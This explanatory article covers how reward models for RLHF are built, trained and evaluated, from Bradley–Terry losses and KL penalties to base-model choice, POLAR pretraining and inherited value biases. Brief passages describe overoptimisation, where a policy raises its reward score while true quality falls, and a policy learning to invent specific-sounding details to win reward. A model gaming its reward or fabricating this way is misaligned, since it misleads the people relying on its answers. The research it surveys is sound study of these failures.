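# Choosing the architecture and size of reward models for predicting human preferences

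## What does a reward model do, and what has to be chosen when building one?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of several responses to a prompt people would prefer. It is mainly used to train language models, the networks behind chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns from their choices, and its scores then stand in for human judgement while the language model trains. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the *policy*.

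Developers need a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses a reward model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) for open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists.

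### Why people cannot judge every response

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a response, the response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The adjusted policy then produces new responses. So the responses that need scoring do not exist until training is under way, and each round has to wait for the previous round's scores.

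In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, which can take thousands of hours of play. They called having people supply the reward directly "prohibitively expensive", so they fitted a reward model to human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. People judged less than 1% of what the system did.

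Scoring every response by hand would also be impractical for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with a reward model. Its reinforcement learning used 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or 500 rounds. Without a reward model, the team of about 40 contractors would have had to score 512 new responses in each round before training could continue, and repeat all 500 rounds for every new setting the researchers wanted to try. Instead, the contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model fitted to those rankings was used in every run.

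An earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts had similar proportions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling, and ran reinforcement learning for a million summaries. Judging each summary by hand would have required roughly fifteen times as many judgements for a single run. Collecting human judgements is slow as well as expensive. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a fairly small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and delivers in weekly batches over six weeks.

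### From a comparison to a score

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. They sample two responses from it to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than marks out of ten in some settings, and just as useful for learning. The preferred response may still be bad, because the labeller only judges it better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

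Labellers can often express degrees of preference, for instance on an eight- or nine-point scale, but the training data usually record only which response they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by having labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

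Next comes the fitting. The reward model takes in the prompt and one response and outputs a number, r. To connect these numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 under which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Chess ratings rest on the same idea, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The training loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice:

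loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives one response 1.2 and the other 0.4. The formula turns the difference, 0.8, into a probability of 0.69 that a labeller prefers the first. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller preferred the second, which had a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17, and the pair changes the weights more. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

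Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so a score of 1.2 may not mean the same thing for a poem as for a tax question.

As the gap between scores grows, the formula's predicted chance of a "wrong" choice approaches zero, but people make mistakes even on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the probability at 95% and would lower the example's 0.69 to 0.67.

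### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

The usual test of a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs held out of training in which the model gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 5.

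A reward model shouldn't be expected to predict human preferences with 100% accuracy, because labellers often disagree. In one hard case from Stiennon and colleagues, seven labellers compared two summaries of a bride-to-be's long post about shopping for a wedding dress. Four preferred the summary that covered more of her worries but got a detail wrong, and three preferred the one that was accurate but left out most of the post. A reward model has to pick one summary, so it can agree with at most four of the seven labellers, or 57%. The researchers chose this example because it was difficult, but across their training data two labellers agreed only 72% of the time.

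InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers and 72.4% for those whose choices were used in training. The models therefore predicted people's choices about as well as people predict each other's, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they had reached the highest accuracy possible.

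That conclusion may be wrong, because noise in either person's choices can lower the agreement between them. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would lose agreement only through the noise of the one person it was compared with. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on grading travel plans, corrects for this by assuming that every annotator finds the right answer with the same probability and otherwise errs at random. With three possible answers, an agreement rate of 71.7% then implies that a typical annotator is right 83.9% of the time. By the same reasoning with two answers, InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% implies a ceiling of about 84%.

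But this assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be the agreement rate itself, 72.6%. The real ceiling is presumably somewhere between these extremes, so we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether an accuracy of 72.4% is almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team mostly collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Agreement also depends on whose judgements are compared. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, while a language model acting as judge matched the majority vote in 72% of cases. Accuracy figures from different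 datasets are therefore hard to compare, and a difference of a few points between two reward models is most meaningful when both were tested on the same pairs.

Some of the disagreement arises because labellers make mistakes and their standards drift over the months. Some arises because tastes differ. One user wants detail that another finds long-winded, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that disagreement can also reflect real differences in values, and that people sometimes give an answer when they have no underlying preference. A single Bradley–Terry score can't distinguish these causes. Two responses get similar scores whether labellers are evenly split between firm, opposite views or are choosing at random.

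### Putting the scores to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but every answer takes N times as much compute to generate. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation in advance by changing the policy itself, commonly with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

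Both methods move the output away from what the original policy would have produced, and towards responses unlike those on which the reward model learned. The standard measure of this movement is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

KL = average of log( p_new(response) / p_start(response) ), over responses drawn from the new policy

To compute the divergence, we sample responses from the new policy, work out how many times more likely each one is under the new policy than under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical.

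For best-of-N there is a shortcut that needs only the number of samples:

KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 64 this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The divergence grows slowly with N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is. For long responses, each of which is very improbable, the formula is close to the true value as long as N is not enormous.

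In reinforcement learning the divergence enters the reward directly. The policy is not trained on the raw score r but on

r(response) − β × log( p_new(response) / p_start(response) )

where β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses near those the reward model saw in training. Their smaller policy, trained with β at 0.05, ended up 18 nats from its starting point, so the penalty averaged 0.9 points of reward, slightly more than the gap between the two responses in the worked example.

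Best-of-N would need at least 180 million samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence of eighteen nats. Yet the same researchers found that when the two methods reached equal average reward, people judged the results to be of similar quality. Reinforcement learning diverges more for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised. Within one method, KL is still a good gauge of how far optimisation has gone. This matters because beyond some point the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Overoptimisation, as this is called, is why *Rufus-Air* leaves its reward-model stage until last.

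### Gold and proxy reward models

To find out where quality starts to fall, researchers need to know the true quality of responses at many distances from the starting policy, for many reward models. Human labels for all of these would cost far too much, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

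Christiano and colleagues had already done something similar in some of their experiments, where a program answered every comparison according to the game's real score.

The set-up measures how well a small network copies a larger one. Any mistake the gold model makes about what people prefer is treated as correct. The gold and proxy models in the 2022 experiments all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that a human judge would not make. The gold model's labels are also always consistent, so they lack the disagreement that limits accuracy on human data.

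Later work has loosened some of these restrictions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Meta's Llama and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from a different family, Alibaba's Qwen3. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 pairs. In some experiments they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, after dividing the score difference by a noise constant. With a constant of 2, the probability of 0.69 in the worked example would fall to 0.60. This imitates careless labellers fairly well, but not labellers whose preferences differ.

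### What the builder has to decide

Building a reward model from a set of comparisons and the loss function above still requires three decisions, which InstructGPT illustrates. The first is which weights to start from. Ouyang and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model that had received extra training on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and got similar results from other versions of GPT-3. The second is the form of the output. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, which makes the model a *scalar* reward model. A *generative* reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and gives its judgment as text.

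The third decision is size. The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train every policy, including one with 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable and using it would have made reinforcement learning require far more compute.

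## Why start from a pretrained language model, and which one?

Judging responses requires an understanding of language and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and preference data are too scarce to teach a reward model either. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, lists eight preference datasets, which range from 13,333 comparisons to the 1.4 million that Meta collected itself. Meta's set contains roughly 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model built from a language model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as in Meta's set.

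Even that comparison overstates how much a model can learn from the preference data. A language model learns by predicting every token, while a reward model learns only from the labels. A label that records which of two responses was preferred carries at most one bit of information, so Meta's 1.4 million labels hold at most 177 kilobytes.

In one question from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response calls it acute and scalene. The incorrect ones call it obtuse, and one of them reasons that 80° is greater than 90°. A network that started from random weights would have to learn numbers, angles and English from labels on examples like this, and would be far more likely to memorise the training pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found with InstructGPT that this happens easily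 even when the network is pretrained.

A pretrained language model already represents much of what a reward model needs. For example, a model that predicts mathematical text well must represent, at least roughly, whether a step is correct, since this affects what comes next. After reading a text, the model has an internal state, a list of a few thousand numbers, which its last layer turns into probabilities for the next token. A scalar reward model replaces that layer with one that turns the same state into a score, and only the new layer's few thousand weights start from scratch. Training on comparisons then mainly has to find the relevant information in the state and connect it to the score.

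### Raw, fine-tuned or chat model

Developers can take a reward model's starting weights from several points in a language model's training. The pretrained model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate good answers to instructions. Further training on preferences, or on tasks with checkable answers, produces the finished chat model.

Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started reward models from three versions of GPT-3: the raw model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers, and the model after training on nine public datasets, mostly of reading comprehension and reasoning questions. All three had the same pretraining, so the similar results suggest only that the later training made little difference.

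Meta started its reward models from chat models, and *Llama 2* explains that this gives the reward model the same knowledge as the chat model. Suppose a policy can correctly name the village where a minor composer was born, but the reward model has no information about the composer. The reward model can't tell the true answer from an invented one, and may give high scores to specific-sounding detail. The policy would then learn to make details up. Meta did not test this argument by comparing chat models with other starting points. Stanford lecture slides repeat the argument but still call it an open question whether to start from a raw model, a fine-tuned one or a fully trained chat model.

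More recent experiments give clearer evidence against starting from the raw model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from different versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same small preference dataset. Several of these versions came from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe whose developers released the model after each stage. The paper tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 response pairs that preceded RewardBench 2. The reward model built from the raw model scored 72.9%. Starting after supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 84.2%, but starting from later Tulu stages lowered it to 81.6% after training on preferences and 80.2% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

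Most of the gain over the raw model came from two of RewardBench's four categories. Accuracy rose from 54% to 71% on deliberately tricky chat questions and from 65% to 85% on safety, but only from 94% to 95% on ordinary chat. This may explain why InstructGPT's starting points seemed interchangeable. Ouyang and colleagues tested on comparisons much like their training data and had told labellers to put helpfulness first, so their data probably contained few cases where refusing was the better response.

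Malik and colleagues also found that every post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was a better starting point than the raw model. They trained 120 reward models on a Tulu dataset of 270,000 pairs, a dataset of 80,000 pairs from the developer Skywork, or both. On RewardBench 2, a reward model usually must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the best score for each combination of starting model and training data, along with math and safety scores for the models trained on both datasets.

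| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Math (both) | Safety (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after preference training | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

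The SFT version of Tulu beats the later versions by 0.7 to 1.5 points with either dataset alone, but falls half a point behind with both. The researchers also did most of their tuning on the SFT version, which may have helped it. So the penalty for starting from a later stage, which Ahrabian and colleagues measured at three to four points with little data, seems to disappear when there are enough comparisons. Who did the post-training matters more, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same raw model, beats all three Tulu versions by at least four points on the combined data.

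But a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the SFT version of Tulu with PPO, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models that started from Tulu and had seen similar prompts mostly raised that average to around 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models that started from Llama Instruct scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy. Lowering the KL penalty didn't remove the gap.

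This supports Meta's practice of starting from the model to be trained, but not necessarily Meta's explanation. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same raw model, so they should encode roughly the same facts. The cause may instead be that the two models produce different kinds of responses.

It is also unclear how general the problem is. Dou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several publicly available reward models. Its average score over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 49.2 with a reward model from the Llama family and to 49.4 with one that started from Google's Gemma. A reward model from an unrelated family clearly can help, then, although the Gemma-based one was more than three times as large, which may have made up for the mismatch.

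### Differences between model families

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built from Llama 3 models. Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether this choice was justified by training reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the same data for all of them and searched for the best learning rate for each. Within each of three size groups, the best alternative beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat the Llama models.

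RewardBench is a weak point of the 40-model comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a later preference dataset, argues that RewardBench is no longer useful for comparing the best reward models. It points out that top scores exceed 95% and that GPT-4 decided which response counted as correct for some of the tricky chat questions. High scores are a minor problem for that comparison, where only the ordinary chat category was close to its maximum. The GPT-4 labels are more troubling, because they could favour base models whose developers used GPT-4's output in training.

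RewardBench 2 reports more mixed results. In the table above, Qwen trails Llama Instruct by about six points when trained on either dataset alone but leads by half a point when trained on both. Much of Qwen's gain from combining the datasets comes from a category called Ties, which tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally valid answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. Qwen scored 62.4 on Ties with the Tulu data, 56.0 with the Skywork data and 87.6 with both. A ranking of base models trained on one preference dataset may therefore not hold when they are trained on another.

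Strengths in particular subjects are more stable. With the combined data, the Qwen-based reward model scores ten points higher than the Llama-based one on math and ten points lower on safety. It also does better on math than reward models that Malik and colleagues built from 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu models. Qwen's chat models are also strong at math, so the skill appears to carry over to reward models. The math category has only 183 questions, so ten points is about 18 questions, but Qwen leads the other small models on it with each of the three data mixtures.

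The 40-model comparison took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from published benchmark results. Several benchmarks correlated with reward-model scores at 0.8 or more, mostly because they separated weak models from strong ones. Single benchmarks were poor at identifying the best few. A formula that combined two coding tests, a test of toxic language, a test of instruction following and the number of parameters did better. Its list of top candidates overlapped with the true list by 18% more, on average, than the best single benchmark's list did. The researchers fitted the formula to the same 40 models, so it may work less well on new ones. A developer could use it to draw up a shortlist and then train reward models only from those models.

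### Pretraining on comparisons without human labels

The base model can also be trained to compare responses before it sees any labels from paid annotators. Online forums provide free comparisons, because users vote on each other's answers. Meta's list includes a dataset of over a million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They trained first on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history, and then on human preferences. The extra stage let the reward model learn more from a small number of human labels. WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model from 2025, extended the approach to about 15 million comparisons.

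Votes still depend on people, and they reflect the tastes of one forum's users. Dou and colleagues removed human judgement from this stage altogether with a method called POLAR (policy discriminative learning). It trains the reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. The training examples come from the following procedure:

1. Take a passage from an ordinary pretraining corpus and keep its opening, between 1 and 1,024 tokens, as the prompt.
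2. Pick two language models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 snapshots of a single model at different points in its training.
3. Have the first model write two continuations, A1 and A2, and the second model write one, B1.
4. Show the reward model the prompt with A1 as a reference, and train it to give A2 a higher score than B1.

The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from before, except that each score now depends on the reference as well:

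loss = −log σ( r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1) )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Recognising authorship may seem to have little to do with quality. The justification comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If training against a reward r with penalty β reaches the best possible policy, that policy satisfies

p_best(response) = p_start(response) × e^(r(response)/β) / Z

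where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(response) = β × log( p_best(response) / p_start(response) ) + constant

Any reward is therefore equivalent to a difference between two policies, the starting policy and the ideal one that training would reach. With β at 0.05, a response that the ideal policy produces ten times as often as the starting policy has a reward 0.12 (0.05 × log 10) higher than a response that both produce equally often. Dou and colleagues concluded that a network able to measure differences between policies would make a good reward model if given an example of the desired behaviour. The formula motivates this idea but doesn't prove it. The pretrained network can only measure resemblance to the example, so a bad example would make it reward bad answers.

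The second stage uses human preferences. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. When the reward model is used to train a policy, it compares each new response with a reference answer, so a person or a strong language model has to supply one for every prompt.

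POLAR still relies on ordinary pretraining. It starts from InternLM2.5, an existing language model, even though its largest version, with 7 billion parameters, had 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text to train on. That training took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning on the human rankings took eight GPU-hours.

On science and engineering questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR picked the response that people preferred 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best of five existing reward models. The new pretraining can't be credited with the whole difference, because POLAR was given the top-ranked response as a reference and had been trained to use one. The other reward models had the same reference in their prompts but hadn't been trained to use it. When Dou and colleagues skipped the pretraining and kept everything else the same, the resulting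 reward models still predicted preferences well.

Reward models with POLAR's pretraining produced better policies. The researchers started with InternLM3 8B as the policy, which averaged 56.5 over 20 benchmarks. Training it with a conventional reward model that used the same human rankings raised the average to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding POLAR's pretraining raised it to 63.2, so pretraining contributed 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain. These experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison with other developers' models because they used the same data and the same size of reward model.

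The researchers also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size. They trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters and measured the loss on unseen examples of the authorship task:

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. The formula gives 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, while guessing would give 0.69. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 9%. A similar formula for training compute C, loss = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342), implies a reduction of about 8% for ten times the compute. Both curves fit the measurements closely, with R² values of about 0.99.

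But they describe how well the network tells language models apart, and a lower loss on that task doesn't necessarily mean better agreement with people. The 1.8-billion and 7-billion versions were about equally good at predicting preferences. Some policies still did better when trained with the larger version. Llama 3.1 8B reached 56.3 with it, compared with 52.7 with the smaller one.

### Values carried over from the base model

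Pretraining also affects which responses a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied this using questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because a reward model can score any response, the researchers could score every token in its vocabulary as an answer and find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones without sampling. They compared ranks because the zero point and scale of the scores differ between reward models.

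Some of the same researchers had earlier found that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave different top answers. The one that started from Gemma ranked variations of "Love" first, while the one that started from Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" first.

To see whether this was part of a pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They sorted words using psychologists' lists for two broad kinds of value: *agency*, which covers individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and *communion*, which covers relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship").

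Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

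The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the reward models weren't just giving high scores to familiar words regardless of the question. On a second word list, which covers moral concerns, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness for the best thing, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Most of these differences did not reverse cleanly for the worst thing, so they are harder to interpret.

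Published reward models differ in more than the language model they started from. For example, three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves, by comparing the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assign to the words as answers. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the chat versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained on preferences.

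They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the same relationship as POLAR: the log of the ratio between two probabilities shows what one model favours relative to the other. The plain ratio is misleading for rare words. A word whose probability drops from one in a million to one in 100 million has a large log ratio, −4.6, although neither model would ever say it. So the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

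score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The rare word now scores about −0.000002, while a word that falls from 40% to 10% scores −0.35. Of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

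More preference data can weaken such a bias. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 training steps, then stayed about the same. On a different dataset, they trained with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and more data narrowed the gap further. Removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs or more, and four of the eight datasets in Meta's list are smaller than that.

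In other cases, the differences persisted despite more training data. A reward model that started from Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between it and the others. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and the method may also preserve the model's biases.

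The bias probably persists because preference data rarely contain a choice between love and freedom. A reward model learns from comparisons that a correct answer is better than a wrong one, or that a clear answer is better than a rambling one. On choices the data don't cover, its scores still depend on the weights it started with. The training method may also have contributed. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions, so training all the weights might have removed more of the bias.

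One-word answers are also an unusual test. Earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens gave similar results, but Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models, so we don't know how much of the bias would reach a chatbot's ordinary responses. If some does, starting the reward model from the policy's own weights would pass on the bias twice, once through the reward and once through the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it began. A reward model from another family would bring in different biases and risk the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found in PPO.

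## What form should the reward model's output take?

Besides scalar and generative reward models, developers can use encoders, which read text in both directions, or calculate a score from the probabilities of a trained policy. These designs differ in whether they take one response at a time or several together, and whether running them twice on the same input can give different results.

### A score from the last token

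The usual design, the scalar reward model, takes in a prompt followed by one response. The network computes an internal, or hidden, state for each token, and the new output layer multiplies the numbers in the last token's state by learned weights and adds up the results:

r(prompt, response) = u · h

Here h is the last token's hidden state and u is the list of weights. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss usually adjusts both u and the rest of the network. The trained model then scores a response in a single pass, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

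The score comes from the last token because almost all chat models are decoders, in which each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a response ends with "The answer is 12. Sorry, it's 14." The state at "12" contains nothing about the correction, and only the last token's state can reflect the whole response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that many developers use the state of a special end-of-sequence token. This token comes after every complete response and has no meaning of its own, so training can turn its state into a summary of the response's quality.

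Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training on one pair affects the scores of other responses. They simplified the problem by assuming that training changes only u. After a small training step, the score of any other response changes in proportion to

h_other · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Training a scalar reward model on a preference pair raises a response's score if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a model that has learned to give higher scores to "sure" can also give higher scores to "absolutely", even if that word never appeared in the preference data.

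### Encoders that read in both directions

Encoders, unlike decoders, learn by filling in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, so every token's state can reflect the whole input. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built the TinyRM family of reward models from ModernBERT, an encoder with 150 million or 400 million parameters.

Pan first tried the conventional approach of adding a classification layer, and then tried labelling every token as part of a good or bad response. Neither worked well, but a fill-in-the-blank question worked much better. The input gives an instruction, such as to choose by mathematical or programming accuracy, followed by two responses numbered 0 and 1. It ends with a sentence naming the better response, but with the number left blank. The model outputs the probability that each number fills the blank, and training raises the probability of the right one.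 This closely resembles the encoder's pretraining task, which may be why it works.

Pan kept the lower layers fixed to preserve what the encoder had learned about language. Some versions also used DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation), which splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and adjusts the direction through a small set of added weights. The best model for reasoning used DoRA, but Pan did not test each technique separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

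The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with its two chat categories merged.

| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| TinyRM, three small specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
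| OpenAssistant's older encoder | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 SteerLM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The large reasoning specialist slightly outscores a reward model 175 times its size. But the overall score of 86.4 comes from three separate networks, each trained and tested on a different kind of prompt. The single model scores almost 11 points lower, and even the three small specialists beat it. Pan also tried to create one general model by averaging the specialists' weights, but this didn't work.

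TinyRM is weakest on conversation, where the large specialist trails the 70-billion-parameter model by 11 points. Pan suggests that chat models benefit from their earlier conversational training, and that there is too little good public preference data on conversation. Consistent with this, further training with one pass through a set of conversations raised the chat score to 83.9. OpenAssistant's encoder also beat the TinyRM specialist on chat at the same size, so the weakness probably isn't inherent to small encoders.

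Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the larger model is not like for like, because TinyRM takes in both responses together, whereas RewardBench's official procedure scores each one separately. Comparing responses directly makes it easier to find, for example, a bug in one of two similar programs. TinyRM also can't score a single response, so best-of-N sampling with it would require comparing the candidates with each other.

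### Verdicts in words

A generative reward model usually receives instructions, the user's prompt and two responses labelled A and B. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes answer-only models, which immediately output the letter of the response they judge better, from thinking models, which write an analysis first.

Training an answer-only model is simple, and the loss is the negative log probability of the correct letter. A thinking model usually has no reference analysis to imitate, so developers often train it by reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgements of the same pair, a program checks each final verdict against the label, and training makes the judgements with matching verdicts more likely.

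An answer-only model is more like a scalar reward model than it may seem. A language model's output layer has a list of weights for every token, so the odds of the two letters follow from the last hidden state:

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = (u_A − u_B) · h

This is the same formula as the scalar one, except that the weights start from those the language model already uses for "A" and "B". The main difference is that the input contains both responses. In another variant, the language model is given one response and asked whether it is good, and the probability of "Yes" is used as the reward. Razin and colleagues found that this variant generalised much like a scalar reward model.

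A thinking reward model differs more from a scalar one, because its verdict also depends on the analysis it has just written. When it compares two answers to an arithmetic problem, it can solve the problem first. A scalar reward model has to do all its computation for an answer in a single forward pass.

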